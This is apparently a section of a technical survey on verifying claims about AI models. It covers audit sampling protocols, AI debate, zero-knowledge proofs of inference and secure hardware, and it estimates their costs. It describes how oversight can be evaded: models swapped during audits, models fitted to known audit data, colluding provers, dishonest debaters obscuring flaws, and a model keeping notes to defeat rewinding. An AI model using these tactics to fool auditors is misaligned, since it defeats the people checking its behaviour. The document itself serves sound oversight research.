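
The auditor draws its sample this way and picks the filter that is right more often on that sample. About 1,200 labels are enough, whether the filters are wrong ten times in a hundred or ten times in a billion. The chosen filter's error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better filter. The companies can supply all but one of the labels.

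### When some errors are worse than others

If models recommend doses, the size of an error matters. Suppose two models differ by 1 mg for each of a thousand patients and by 5,000 mg for one other patient. Sampling all disagreements with equal probability will probably miss the 5,000 mg difference, which matters most. The auditor therefore samples patients in proportion to the difference between the two recommendations, so each draw has an 83% chance of selecting that patient.

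For each sampled patient, the auditor calculates each model's share of their combined error, then chooses the model with the smaller average share. Let D be the average distance between the two recommendations and L the better model's average error. With this sampling, the better model's average share is at most L/D. If the worse model's average error is more than (3 + ε)L, the recommendations must be more than (2 + ε)L apart on average, so the better model's average share is below 1/(2 + ε), which is less than half.

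The guarantee is correspondingly weaker. The chosen model's error is at most 3 + ε times the better model's, so a model that is off by 30 mg on average might still be chosen over one that is off by 10 mg.

### What the auditor has to be able to look up

The protocols for rare differences need two kinds of access that a hospital may not have. The auditor must be able to get a label for any question it chooses and look up how often any given question occurs.

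Suppose the auditor has only old cases with known outcomes and can't request new labels. One filter makes no errors, and the other differs from it on a single question, which makes up a share η of what patients ask. The company with the worse filter insists that its own filter's label is correct. The auditor can't tell which company is lying until that question turns up among the old cases, which takes on the order of 1/η cases, or about a thousand at η = 0.001.

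Now suppose that everyone knows every correct label but the auditor can't look up how often questions occur. Each filter is wrong on exactly one question, and patients ask only one of those two. Each company claims that patients never ask the question its own filter gets wrong. The auditor again needs on the order of 1/η questions from patients before seeing either of the two.

By the same reasoning, the earlier bound on fresh samples also holds with two provers. Suppose company A behaves as an honest prover would if the assistant's error rate were 11%, and company B as one would if it were 15%. Their messages are then the same whichever rate is true, so the auditor can tell the two cases apart only from its own sample, which takes on the order of 1/g² questions. A second evaluator therefore reduces the number of verdicts the auditor needs, but not the number of patients' questions it has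 to collect.

A generator with a replayable seed does better, because every seed is equally likely and the auditor knows the distribution exactly.

### Why the provers may need exponential time

Finding every question on which two filters differ can require an enormous search. Suppose a patient's record contains 100 yes/no facts, and each filter raises an alarm for exactly one combination of them. A company that can only run the filters may have to try nearly all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations to find where they differ.

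Being able to read the filters' code doesn't remove the difficulty. Canetti and colleagues show that a fast protocol without additive slack would also solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving three yes/no variables, has a solution. Filter A raises an alarm if its input solves the conditions and the first variable is "yes", and filter B if the input solves them and the first variable is "no". A coin toss decides which filter counts as the ground truth. If a solution exists, the filters differ and only one of them is free of errors, so the protocol must choose that one at least two thirds of the time. If there is no solution, neither filter raises an alarm, and the protocol's choice matches the coin only half the time. Repeating the experiment therefore shows whether a solution exists.

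Many researchers assume that 3-SAT takes exponential time (the Exponential Time Hypothesis). *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) mentions results, found by AI and still under review, that would refute this hypothesis if correct. In that case, the provers who can read the code might need less than exponential time, although the search could still be impractically slow. The argument about provers who can only run the filters would not change.

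The search is feasible for simple models. If each filter depends on only ten known facts, the companies have to try at most 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, however many other facts the record contains. For anything like a language model, only the version with some additive slack is realistic.

### If neither evaluator is honest

If the two evaluators collude, they can send the same false list. The auditor then sees no disagreement, makes no query and accepts the result. Ten random checks would have about an 89% chance of exposing a shared list that is 20% false, but only an 18% chance if the list is 2% false. To protect against any collusion at g = 0.04, the auditor needs the same 185 checks as with one company. Assuming that the two are rivals therefore saves 184 verdicts, or about 15 hours of a pharmacist's time. For a single audit at this precision, that saving may be too small to justify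 the risk of collusion.

In the proofs, an honest prover is one whose answers are all correct, so good intentions aren't enough. Two evaluators who use similar judge models will share some mistakes, and the auditor never sees those mistakes because the two lists match there. In the panel of nine judge models described earlier, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Differences in scoring can mislead the auditor even when one company is honest. Suppose A's pharmacists disagree with the auditor's on 1% of answers, while B falsifies 3% and scores the rest exactly as the auditor's pharmacists would. If the two sets don't overlap, the auditor will side with B on a quarter of the answers where A and B disagree. An auditor who checks only one of these answers, chosen at random, has a 25% chance of discarding A's honest list and relying on B's false one. Checking 15 and going by the majority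 reduces that chance to about 2%.

In practice, both evaluators are likely to be self-interested. Canetti and colleagues suggest that their guarantees often seem to hold when the provers have opposite goals, since each gains by exposing the other. As evidence, they cite an older protocol for checking computations with two competing servers, which self-interested parties use commercially. But that setting is easier because the referee can repeat any disputed step exactly, which isn't possible with a pharmacist's judgement.

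Competing companies also share some goals. A and B disagree about whose filter is better, but both gain if regulators believe that such filters are safe. So a contest between them is better for choosing a product than for deciding whether either product is good enough.

### Paying for the truth

The auditor could try to make honesty profitable, an idea that comes from rational proofs, which Azar and Micali introduced in 2012. The prover in a rational proof wants only the largest payment, and is neither honest nor malicious.

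Suppose a company reports an error rate q. The auditor evaluates one random answer, sets x to 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and pays the company F · (1 − (x − q)²). If the true rate is μ, the average payment is

F · (1 − μ(1 − μ) − (μ − q)²),

which is largest when q = μ. A single check is enough to make the truth the most profitable report, but the incentive is weak. A company that reports 10% when the true rate is 15% loses only 0.05², or 0.25%, of F. If the lie helps it make the $1,000,000 sale in Shafer's example, F would have to be at least $400 million to deter it.

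A fine works better if a rival exposes every lie, because the fine then only has to exceed the $1,000,000 gain from lying. But the company could pay its rival to copy the false scores. To prevent that, the reward for exposing a lie has to exceed what the company could offer, so it must also be above $1,000,000. Canetti and colleagues likewise propose large rewards for a prover who exposes the other's inconsistencies, and harsh penalties for the one who is caught.

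The tolerances also affect incentives. If the auditor can't distinguish error rates less than η apart, a company gains nothing by improving its model beyond that point. With a purely multiplicative slack, the company continues to gain from improvement, because an error rate of zero still beats any other.

### Debate over a chain of reasoning

An error rate is an average of separate verdicts. Other safety claims are the conclusion of a long argument, where many steps need human judgement and later steps depend on earlier ones. The company might submit a 300-page case that its assistant is safe for children. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for claims of this kind. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person judges which is right.

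Debate uses a second model because the best-known proofs with a single prover need an exact description of every step of a computation, and nobody can write a pharmacist's judgement as a formula. When a computation can consult that judgement as a black box, the theorem about debate still holds, but the main theorems about single provers fail.

The original theory let both debaters use unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require that the honest debater be able to win with not much more computation than solving the problem takes. For a computation of a million steps, this is about 20 million steps, ignoring constant factors, while the dishonest debater may still use an unlimited number. One debater supplies the steps of the argument, the other disputes one of them, and a person judges only that step. The number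 of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. In one of their examples, a person who reads a few sentences can give feedback on an entire legal contract.

In this kind of debate, human judgement is scarce, as ground truth is in refereed learning. The debaters predict what people would say instead of consulting them during the exchange. Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the human judgements mainly for training. Once the models are in use, nobody judges the debates, and users trust an answer unless the opposing model finds a flaw. An auditor who adopted that arrangement would depend entirely on the opposing model to find flaws.

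An honest opponent may still fail. Suppose the company splits its safety case into 100 claims about drug interactions. One is false, but neither side can tell which. The opponent may be certain that the conclusion is wrong but have no specific claim to dispute. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which arose in debate experiments in 2020. The 2023 protocol avoids it by requiring the debaters to write out the whole argument, which can be very long, in steps that a person could judge.

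*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. The opponent, now called the estimator, gives a probability that each of the 100 claims is true, instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a probability to challenge as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover can't find a probability that is clearly wrong, the estimator wins. The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself.

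This protocol can reject sound arguments. If the estimator gives each of 100 true claims a probability of 99%, and the claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%. The prover can hardly object to any single 99% estimate, even though together they make its conclusion unlikely. To win, an honest prover needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts shift slightly, a property Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is more likely to be stable if it rests on many overlapping tests, of which a few may fail. The protocol's protection against false claims doesn't depend on stability. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 revision uses the separate probability of each claim and corrects the proof.

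Some experimental evidence supports having an opponent. Zhang and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which people or language models judged answers after hearing from either one adviser or two opposing ones. Judges were more accurate with two opposing advisers than with a single adviser who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human advisers, many mistakes happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

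### One prover and a conclusion that tolerates errors

Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two equally capable models with the right incentives, and that one of them must be truthful. Their alternative in *How to Avoid Debate* needs only one prover, but it works only for the robust computations described earlier, which tolerate changes to a share ε of the answers.

The prover lists every question a person would have to answer during the computation, along with the answers, and proves by standard methods that these answers lead to the claimed output. The auditor then has people spot-check the answers. If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be false, so at ε = 5% the auditor needs 59 checks, as with the padded list of website visitors.

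Arguments in which later questions depend on earlier answers are harder to check, because the prover can change the later questions by changing one early answer. The protocol therefore has the prover send checksums of its answers at the start, one for each level of questions, and then works backwards from the conclusion. With five levels, the auditor needs about five times as many human judgements. A version that relies on cryptography avoids this increase, but protects only against provers with limited computing power.

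An auditor with only one prover needs some condition like robustness. If the output can depend on every answer, the prover can reverse it by falsifying one, so the auditor would have to check them all. Two competing provers remove this problem, as certifiable sum shows. The auditor can therefore either use two provers and trust that one is honest, or use one and draw only conclusions that have a margin for error.

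Guan and colleagues reduce the auditor's computing time by rewinding the prover. If the prover is an AI model that the auditor runs itself, the auditor can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask another. Restoring the state erases the model's memory of the first question, so it can't adapt its second answer to it. In a test where a small image classifier stood in for human judgement, the auditor needed a median of about 76 judgements to check computations that used up to 67 million. The probability of accepting a false output was below one in a trillion. But if those 76 judgements were independent random checks, they could reach that probability only for computations that tolerate about 30% false answers. At a tolerance of 1%, the auditor would need nearly 2,800 checks.

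Rewinding also fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the auditor doesn't restore. It can't work on a company, because the staff remember what the auditor has asked.

### What happens when people answer wrongly

The protocols make different assumptions about the people who supply the judgements.

| Protocol | Who must be honest to stop a false claim | Auditor's human judgements | Assumption about human answers |
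|---|---|---|---|
| Refereed learning | One of two evaluators | 1 | Fixed and correct |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The opponent | A constant number | They define the truth, and may vary at random |
| Prover–estimator debate | The estimator | Few | They define the truth, and the argument must be stable |
| One prover, robust computation | Nobody | About 1/ε per level | Fixed, but a share ε can be wrong without changing the output |
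| One prover with rewinding | Nobody, if the model can't keep notes | About 1/ε | The same |

The robust computation comes closest to allowing for mistakes, and Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making it more tolerant by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people. But this protects only the conclusion, so when rechecking answers, the auditor would still have to count mismatches instead of rejecting at the first one.

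In a debate, human mistakes are more dangerous than their average rate suggests. A person who misjudges 1% of all steps may misjudge nearly all steps of some kind, and a dishonest debater can steer the dispute to a step of that kind. The 2023 model rules this out only by treating whatever people answer as the truth. With random checks, the prover can't choose which answers people will judge again.

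## What do cryptographic proofs of an evaluation establish?

The audits described so far depend on the company using one fixed model throughout. A company that runs its assistant on its own servers could switch models unnoticed, for instance by sending the auditor's questions to its best model and patients' questions to a cheaper one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a variant called fairwashing, in which a provider gives users a biased model but substitutes an unbiased one during audits.

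A company can commit to one model by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and can later prove that its results come from that model while keeping the model secret. The proof covers only the computation, but the result of an evaluation also depends on the test data and the scoring.

### Proving a score of 92%

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that works for many kinds of model. Suppose the company wants to show that its filter, which decides which questions go to a pharmacist, is right on 920 of 1,000 published test questions (92%). The filter answers yes or no and the correct labels are public, so a program can do all the scoring.

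1. The company publishes a hash of the filter's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so publishing it commits the company to those weights.
2. The company runs the filter on each question and generates a proof that the weights with this hash give this output.
3. It combines the 1,000 proofs into a certificate.
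4. Anyone can check the certificate with a public key and compare the outputs with the labels, without seeing the weights.

The proofs are zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing except that the claim is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced this idea in the 1985 paper that defined interactive proofs. South and colleagues use zkSNARKs, zero-knowledge proofs that are short, quick to check and need only one message. In practice, their proofs also reveal the general type of model, such as whether it is a transformer.

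To build a proof, software breaks the filter's run into small equations, such as one number being the product of two others. A small language model in South and colleagues' tests needed 9.4 million equations. If the company alters an output, at least one equation fails, but a check of one random equation might have only a 1 in 9.4 million chance of finding it. The software therefore encodes all the numbers in polynomials so that two polynomials are identical exactly when all the equations hold. Two different polynomials of degree 100 million agree at no more than 100 million points, so a check at one random point out of about 10⁷⁶ will almost certainly expose the false equation.

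Unlike the spot check, this method isn't secure against a prover with unlimited computing power, who could break the commitments. South and colleagues' system also needs a setup file derived from a secret random number, and anyone who knew that number could forge proofs. To guard against this, many people usually contribute to the number and then destroy their shares, so a forger would need every share.

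The simplest certificate contains all 1,000 outputs. Anyone can then count the errors or look for patterns in them, but a competitor could use the outputs to train a copy of the filter. The company can add another proof that hides the outputs and reveals only the score, but doing so takes more computing and prevents others from examining the errors.

### What the certificate leaves open

A valid certificate establishes that the weights with the published hash give the right output on 920 of these 1,000 questions. It doesn't establish that the hospital's patients' questions go to the same filter, because the company might use different weights in practice. It also doesn't establish that the filter will be right on 92% of those questions, because a filter can score well on a published test by memorising the labels. *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance*, by projectvail, likewise treats verifiability,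 the ability to prove that an output came from the stated model, as separate from accuracy.

The proof also takes the labels as given, so it can't show that a pharmacist's judgements are right. Couteau and colleagues observe that research on verifiable machine learning has mostly dealt with proving that an evaluation's computations were done correctly, and much less with statistical guarantees about the model. They consider connecting such proofs with their own protocols one of the most important directions for further work.

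An auditor could combine the two methods in a spot check. The company commits to its assistant, the auditor sends 21,900 questions, and the company returns all the answers with its pharmacists' scores. The auditor then picks 185 entries at random. The company proves that those 185 answers came from the committed assistant, and the auditor's pharmacists judge them. False answers and false scores are equally likely to be detected, so the spot check's soundness guarantee still holds. The auditor never has to run the assistant, and the company has to prove the origin of fewer than 1% of its answers.

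### When the company knows the audit data

A certified score can be very different from a model's real performance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a dishonest provider could certify that a model was more than 99% accurate on the audit data, although it was less than 30% accurate on fresh samples from the same distribution. The provider could do this without breaking any cryptography. The certificate was true of the fixed audit set, but the model and the audit set weren't independent of each other. Luck and colleagues found that many certification schemes are vulnerable to this because their definitions of security cover only the model's behaviour on the fixed set.

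A fresh random sample would expose such a model quickly. If a model is right on 30% of questions, it has about a 1 in 600 million chance of getting at least 19 out of 20 fresh ones right. The protocol that Luck and colleagues propose therefore puts the steps in this order:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh audit set from the population and sends it to the company.
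3. The company proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes the test on this set.
4. The auditor accepts if the proof is valid.

They prove that the protocol meets four requirements:

- Completeness: a model that has the claimed property passes, except when the sample is unlucky.
- Binding: the company can't replace the model after committing to it.
- Zero knowledge: the auditor learns only whether the model passes.
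- Relaxed knowledge soundness: a company that passes almost certainly has a model that matches the commitment and satisfies a looser version of the property in the whole population.

The looser property serves the same purpose as the tolerance gap. The proof keeps the model secret and fixed, but with a gap of 4 points, the audit set still needs about 4,600 fresh questions, as many as an auditor working alone would need.

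The fourth requirement concerns knowledge because a hash alone doesn't show that the company has a model. In the security proof, an imaginary extractor recovers a model from any prover that passes. The extractor then rewinds the prover and repeats the test with fresh audit sets to confirm that the model is good. A prover that used a different model each time would have to break the commitment.

When fresh data are hard to get, a company might try to use its training data to certify that the model will generalise. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) takes this approach. It assumes that the training data are authenticated and excludes attacks with forged data from its threat model, so the hospital would have to trust whoever authenticated the data.

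### What a proof costs for a language model

Proving a computation takes much longer than carrying it out. Anchuri and colleagues put the usual overhead at a factor of 1,000 or more, but it can be smaller. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, which collects published figures, lists 0.008 seconds to run one small network and 0.6 seconds to prove the run, a factor of 75.

The table includes two systems built for language models, zkLLM and the more recent NanoZK. The figures come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work, so they are only a rough guide.

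| What the proof covers | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, an older type of language model, 29,000 parameters | 35 s | 0.1 s | 41 kB | South and colleagues |
| nanoGPT, a small transformer, 250,000 parameters | 46 min | 2.7 s | 0.7 MB | South and colleagues |
| zkLLM, models of up to 13 billion parameters | about 15 min | – | – | Anchuri and colleagues |
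| NanoZK, one feed-forward part of a transformer | 6.3 s, or 43 s with setup | 0.02 s | – | noze |
| NanoZK, one transformer block of width 768 (projected) | 68 s | – | – | noze |

The specialised methods make proving much faster. zkLLM can produce a proof for a model about 50,000 times larger than South and colleagues' nanoGPT in a third of the time. NanoZK would take about 14 minutes for a model with twelve of the blocks in the last row. Proving only some of the blocks would be faster, but full soundness requires proving all of them.

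If the filter were the size of nanoGPT, one machine would take about 32 days to prove its 1,000 outputs. The proofs would take up 700 megabytes, and checking them would take 45 minutes. If the filter had 13 billion parameters and each proof took as long as zkLLM's, proving the outputs would take about 10 days. Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. The company needs a 219-gigabyte key to prove nanoGPT's outputs, and South and colleagues found that the size of this key was the main limit on larger models.

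The filter needs only one proof per question because it gives a one-word answer. An assistant writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and South and colleagues' method requires a separate proof for each token. Proving a 200-token answer from nanoGPT would take more than six days of computing. But the company can send the patient the answer immediately and generate the proofs later, on as many machines as it likes.

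Proving time is roughly proportional to the number of operations in the model. If zkLLM's proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model using all of its one trillion parameters would take about 19 hours per proof. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that recent governance analyses describe zero-knowledge proofs as promising but impractical for the largest models, though they dispute this for training.

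### Checking random paths instead of every step

Anchuri and colleagues reduce proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the computation. The server commits to the weights in advance. For each answer, it also commits to the execution trace, the list of all the network's intermediate values.

1. The client picks a random value in the network's output layer.
2. The server reveals that value, the values in the previous layer that it depends on, and the weights that connect them. The client recalculates the value and rejects if the result differs.
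3. The client picks one of those earlier values at random and repeats the check, continuing until it reaches the input, which it already knows.

Both commitments are Merkle trees. The server hashes the values, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash remains. To prove that a revealed value is one of a billion it committed to, the server has to send only about 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte.

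Checking values along a path works better than checking unconnected values. In Anchuri and colleagues' experiments, inconsistencies appeared mainly in the late layers, so a random check in an early layer would usually pass even when the output was wrong. A path always goes through the late layers and ends at an input the server can't change.

The method relies on the observation that two models with very different outputs must also differ internally. It provides what Anchuri and colleagues call other-model soundness, which covers the case where a server runs a substantially different model and submits that model's trace. The chance of missing the substitution is at most the probability that the outputs differ but the traces are similar, plus the probability that the check misses traces that do differ. Experiments can estimate both probabilities. In tests on the image classifier ResNet-18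 and the language model Llama-2-7B, the path check never missed a model that behaved very differently.

A malicious server could also invent a trace or tamper with the right model's output. Several natural attempts failed in the experiments, but Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated tampering with a language model's output can make the chance of detection very low. They leave soundness against every kind of cheating as an open problem for such models. They say their analysis does cover every kind of cheating when the output is only yes or no, as with the hospital's filter, because the server can only flip the answer. But that reason doesn't obviously rule out a forged trace.

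The client also sees some of the weights and intermediate values, so the check isn't zero-knowledge. A slightly compressed copy of the model might pass, because the guarantee applies only when the outputs differ substantially.

Even a weak check can deter cheating if clients use it often. If clients check every answer once, and each check has a 5% chance of exposing a substitute model, a company that cheats loses money on average when the fine is more than 20 times what it saves per answer. Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version with two competing servers, at least one of which is honest. This version finds the wrong answer in a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the model's size.

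### Running the evaluation in secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The company supplies the weights, the auditor supplies the test questions, and both inspect the evaluation program beforehand. The processor hashes the program and the data, then signs the hashes and the score with a key the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.

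In secure hardware, the evaluation runs at close to normal speed, even for large models. The auditor can also encrypt its questions so that only the isolated program can read them, and then reuse them on a later version of the model. With a zero-knowledge proof, the company has to see the questions in order to run the model on them, and it could train the next version on them. A judge model can also run in the secure hardware, but a pharmacist's verdict still has to come from outside.

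In exchange, the auditor has to trust the manufacturer to design the processor properly and certify only genuine keys. It also has to trust that nobody can extract a key from the hardware, even though the company or its hosting provider usually has the machine. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from earlier processors of this kind. Anyone with a working key can sign any score, so one extracted key makes the signatures worthless until the manufacturer revokes it. To reduce these risks, the auditor could keep the machine on its own premises or require matching results from two manufacturers' hardware.

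### A model that changes after the audit

A commitment helps after the audit only if someone checks that patients' answers come from the committed model. South and colleagues propose letting users challenge the company to prove that the weights with the certified hash produced an answer they received. The company fails the challenge if it can't provide the proof. The proof has to allow for small rounding differences. If the assistant chooses its words partly at random, the company also has to record the random numbers used.

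Each successful challenge covers only one answer. If the company uses a cheaper model for 1% of its answers, 299 random challenges have a 95% chance of exposing the substitution. At 15 minutes per proof, those challenges would take about three days of computing. The company must not know in advance which answers it will have to prove, and users need signed copies of the answers so that the company can't deny having sent them.

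An honest company will also want to change its model, for instance to fix mistakes. Couteau and colleagues point out that a certificate covers only the model, generator and scoring rule used in the audit, so any update requires a new certificate. The company can't reuse questions it has already seen, so if it updates its assistant every week and each certificate takes 4,600 questions, it will need about 240,000 questions a year.

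Without a commitment, the auditor might rely on the possibility of repeating its questions to deter the company from changing its model. Couteau and colleagues mention research on how well audits withstand such changes. How much the repeated questions would constrain the company depends on how flexible the model is. Suppose a model warns a doctor when a drug level is above a single cut-off, and the auditor has seen no warning at 4.9 and a warning at 5.1. To preserve both answers, the company must keep the cut-off between 4.9 and 5.1, so it can change the warnings only for patients in that range. If the model is a large neural network, the company could preserve every audited answer and still change most of the others. For such a model, no choice of audit questions can replace a commitment or continued checks on the answers that patients receive.

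*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) says that existing fairness audits either overlook ways a dishonest provider can pass or require continued checks, which are inconvenient because they involve real users. It proposes a cryptographic framework meant to avoid both problems.

### Can verification weaken accountability?

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that verification can lead people to trust AI companies more than they should. Technical methods have to turn a complicated governance question into a claim that a computer can check. The three argue that researchers doing this rely on shared, unexamined assumptions, and that the resulting fallacies create loopholes for dishonest developers. Couteau and colleagues, including Paris, similarly note that a company can manipulate an evaluation through its choice of data, metric and training settings,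 even if it correctly proves every computation.

Suppose the filter is right 90% of the time, and the company tries it on 20 test sets of 500 questions each. The filter has about an 80% chance of scoring at least 92% on at least one set, and the company can publish a valid proof of that score.

An overall score can also hide a serious weakness. If the filter is right on 95% of questions from most patients but only 65% of those from a group that asks a tenth of all questions, its overall accuracy is 92%. South and colleagues give the example of face recognition, where a good overall figure can conceal much better results for white and male faces. Outsiders could find the difference from a certificate that includes all the outputs, but not from one that reveals only the score. A regulator who accepts a score-only certificate instead of access to the model may never be able to investigate a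 problem that nobody anticipated.

Some of these loopholes have technical remedies. The public random draw described earlier prevents the company from choosing the best of 20 sets, and Luck and colleagues' protocol prevents it from fitting the model to the audit data. The auditor can also require separate scores for the groups it is concerned about, if it knows in advance which groups those are.

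The objection also has to be weighed against how little outsiders can check now. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 public claims by 12 model developers and found that only 21% were directly verifiable from the information released with them. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims in evaluation reports and model cards (developers' descriptions of their models) and found that only 38% were well supported. Among the safety claims, the figure was 26%. Ambiguity was one of the main problems Chaudhury found. To generate a proof, a company has to specify the model, the test set and the scoring rule exactly, which would remove much of this ambiguity, although the company could still choose an uninformative test.

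Proofs might give regulators access they don't have today. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute suggests that a regulator could ask detailed questions about a model's internals and data and get proven answers without seeing either. At the time of the summary, the system it describes worked only for logistic regression, which is far simpler than a language model.

Despite these replies, people can still read too much into a certificate. The risk is greatest when a company offers a proof in place of other ways to find faults. Paris and colleagues themselves call for rigorous verification that combines technical and non-technical methods. For example, the hospital could insist on the right to investigate any answer that leads to a complaint, even if the assistant has a valid certificate.

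## What would a verified evaluation cost in practice?

An auditor can't work out what a protocol costs from sample sizes and message lengths alone, because prices vary so much. Running a cheap model on one test task can cost a fifth of a cent, while a laboratory experiment can cost thousands of dollars. The cheapest protocol depends mostly on which item is expensive.

### One formula for both bills

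Let S be the price of obtaining one sample, R of running the model on it, L of a ground-truth label, M of a message round and P of a cryptographic proof. A party that needs n_S samples, n_R runs and so on pays

n_S·S + n_R·R + n_L·L + n_M·M + n_P·P.

The auditor and the company each have their own costs. The table gives the quantities for the hospital's audit, assuming a gap of 4 points, true error rates up to 15% and a 5% chance of a wrong verdict. It uses the normal approximation, which gives lower numbers than the cautious formula.

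| Arrangement | Auditor's samples | Auditor's model runs | Auditor's labels | Company's runs and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | – |
| One company, spot check | 6,400 | 185 | 185 | 6,400 |
| One company, replayable generator | 185 | 185 | 185 | 6,400 |
| Judge model, correlation 0.7 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 770 | – |
| Judge model, correlation 0.9 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 345 | – |
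| Two companies, one honest | 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 1,200 each |

The judge rows show the cheapest mix of labels and judge scores at the hospital's prices, given below. The auditor can buy fewer labels if it buys more judge scores, because the variance of the corrected estimate is σ²[(1 − r²)/n + r²/N]. Here n is the number of labels, N is the total number of judge scores, σ² is the variance of a single human score, and r is the correlation between judge and human scores.

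Ignoring the cost of messages and proofs, the auditor pays 6,400·S + 185·(R + L) for a spot check with the company's help and 1,200·(S + R + L) without that help. The spot check is cheaper only if a sample costs less than about a fifth as much as an evaluation. The auditor can relax this condition by sending fewer questions and checking more of them. With 2,850 questions and 370 checks, the spot check is cheaper if a sample costs less than about half as much as an evaluation.

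The spot check looks less favourable when the company's and the auditor's costs are added together. Even if samples are free, it lowers the total only if the company can evaluate an answer for less than about a sixth of what the auditor pays, or has already done the evaluations for its own purposes.

### An automatically graded test

*CFAgentBench* (2026) tests AI agents on financial work for construction companies. Running its 40 tasks five times each cost between $0.78 and $2.98 with open-weight models (0.4 to 1.5 cents per run), and would have cost about $57 with Claude Opus 4.8 at list prices (about 28.5 cents per run). We can treat the grading as free.

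Suppose a company claims that its agent succeeds in about half of its attempts at these 40 tasks. At that rate, an auditor working alone needs about 2,400 runs to detect a gap of 4 percentage points, which costs $9 to $36 with an open-weight model. If we assume that one message round takes an hour of staff time at $100, that round costs more than all 2,400 runs.

With Opus, an auditor working alone would pay about $680. A spot check would reduce the auditor's bill to about $150, including one round, but the company would pay about $3,600 for 12,550 runs, so a prover isn't worth having here.

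The cost of new test items can make a spot check more expensive than an audit done alone, even when grading is free. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents reason about what others know, reports a cost of up to $0.256 to run a task once. Producing a usable task with the full pipeline costs $9.70, because most generated candidates fail the quality checks. To test a claim about new tasks of this kind, an auditor working alone would pay 2,400 × ($9.70 + $0.256), or about $23,900. With the company's help, the auditor would pay about $122,000, five times as much, because a spot check would need 12,550 new tasks.

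### A harm-rate audit with human raters

Suppose the hospital's pharmacists now judge whether each of the assistant's answers could harm a patient, and the company claims a harm rate of 10%. We assume a pharmacist costs $60 an hour, so a five-minute verdict costs $5. We also assume that collecting a patient's question and removing personal details costs $0.20, and that each message round costs the auditor $100.

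*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens in September 2025. If the question and the answer take 500 tokens each, running the model once costs 4.5 cents. A judge model at the same prices that reads 1,500 tokens and writes 100 costs 3 cents per answer. Newer prices would barely change the total, because the pharmacist accounts for 95% of the cost of an evaluated question.

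For the ordinary spot check, the auditor's bill is 6,400 × $0.20 + 185 × $5.045 + $100, or about $2,300. The other bills are calculated the same way.

| Arrangement | Auditor's bill | Company's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone | $6,300 | – |
| Spot check, 6,400 questions | $2,300 | $32,300 |
| Spot check, 2,850 questions | $2,500 | $14,400 |
| Replayable generator, 1 cent per question (assumed) | $1,000 | $32,400 |
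| Judge model, correlation 0.7 | $4,700 | – |
| Judge model, correlation 0.9 | $2,600 | – |
| Two companies, one honest | $450 | $6,100 each |

The shorter spot check costs the auditor about $200 more than the longer one but saves the company about $18,000, so the two sides should negotiate the length of the list.

Messages and proofs can cost more than the checks. The 185 checks cost about $930. If a person has to approve all 15 rounds of a tree check, those rounds cost $1,500. Assuming a machine rents for $3 an hour, a cryptographic proof that takes 15 minutes costs $0.75, so proving 185 one-word answers costs about $140. If the answers are 200 tokens long and every token needs its own proof, proving them costs about $28,000.

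The spot-check and two-company figures hold only if everyone's raters give the same verdicts. The human raters in *EUDAIMONIA* disagreed far too often to detect a gap of 4 points, and measuring the disagreement by double scoring 1,300 answers would cost $13,000 in pharmacists' time. For most harm-rate audits, the realistic choice is therefore between the auditor's own labels and a corrected judge model, and it depends on the cost of human labels.

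### Small groups and rare failures

If the claim concerns only a group that makes up 2% of patients, the auditor has to collect 50 questions on average to find one from that group. This raises the effective price of a sample from $0.20 to $10, about twice the price of an evaluation.

An auditor who works alone and can see group membership before scoring collects 60,000 questions for $12,000 and evaluates 1,200 of them for about $6,100. The total of about $18,000 is nearly three times the cost of the audit for all patients. The ordinary spot check, which uses the company's help, would need 320,000 questions and cost the auditor about $65,000, more than three times as much as working alone. A faithful generator of the group's questions would bring the auditor's cost back down to about $1,000.

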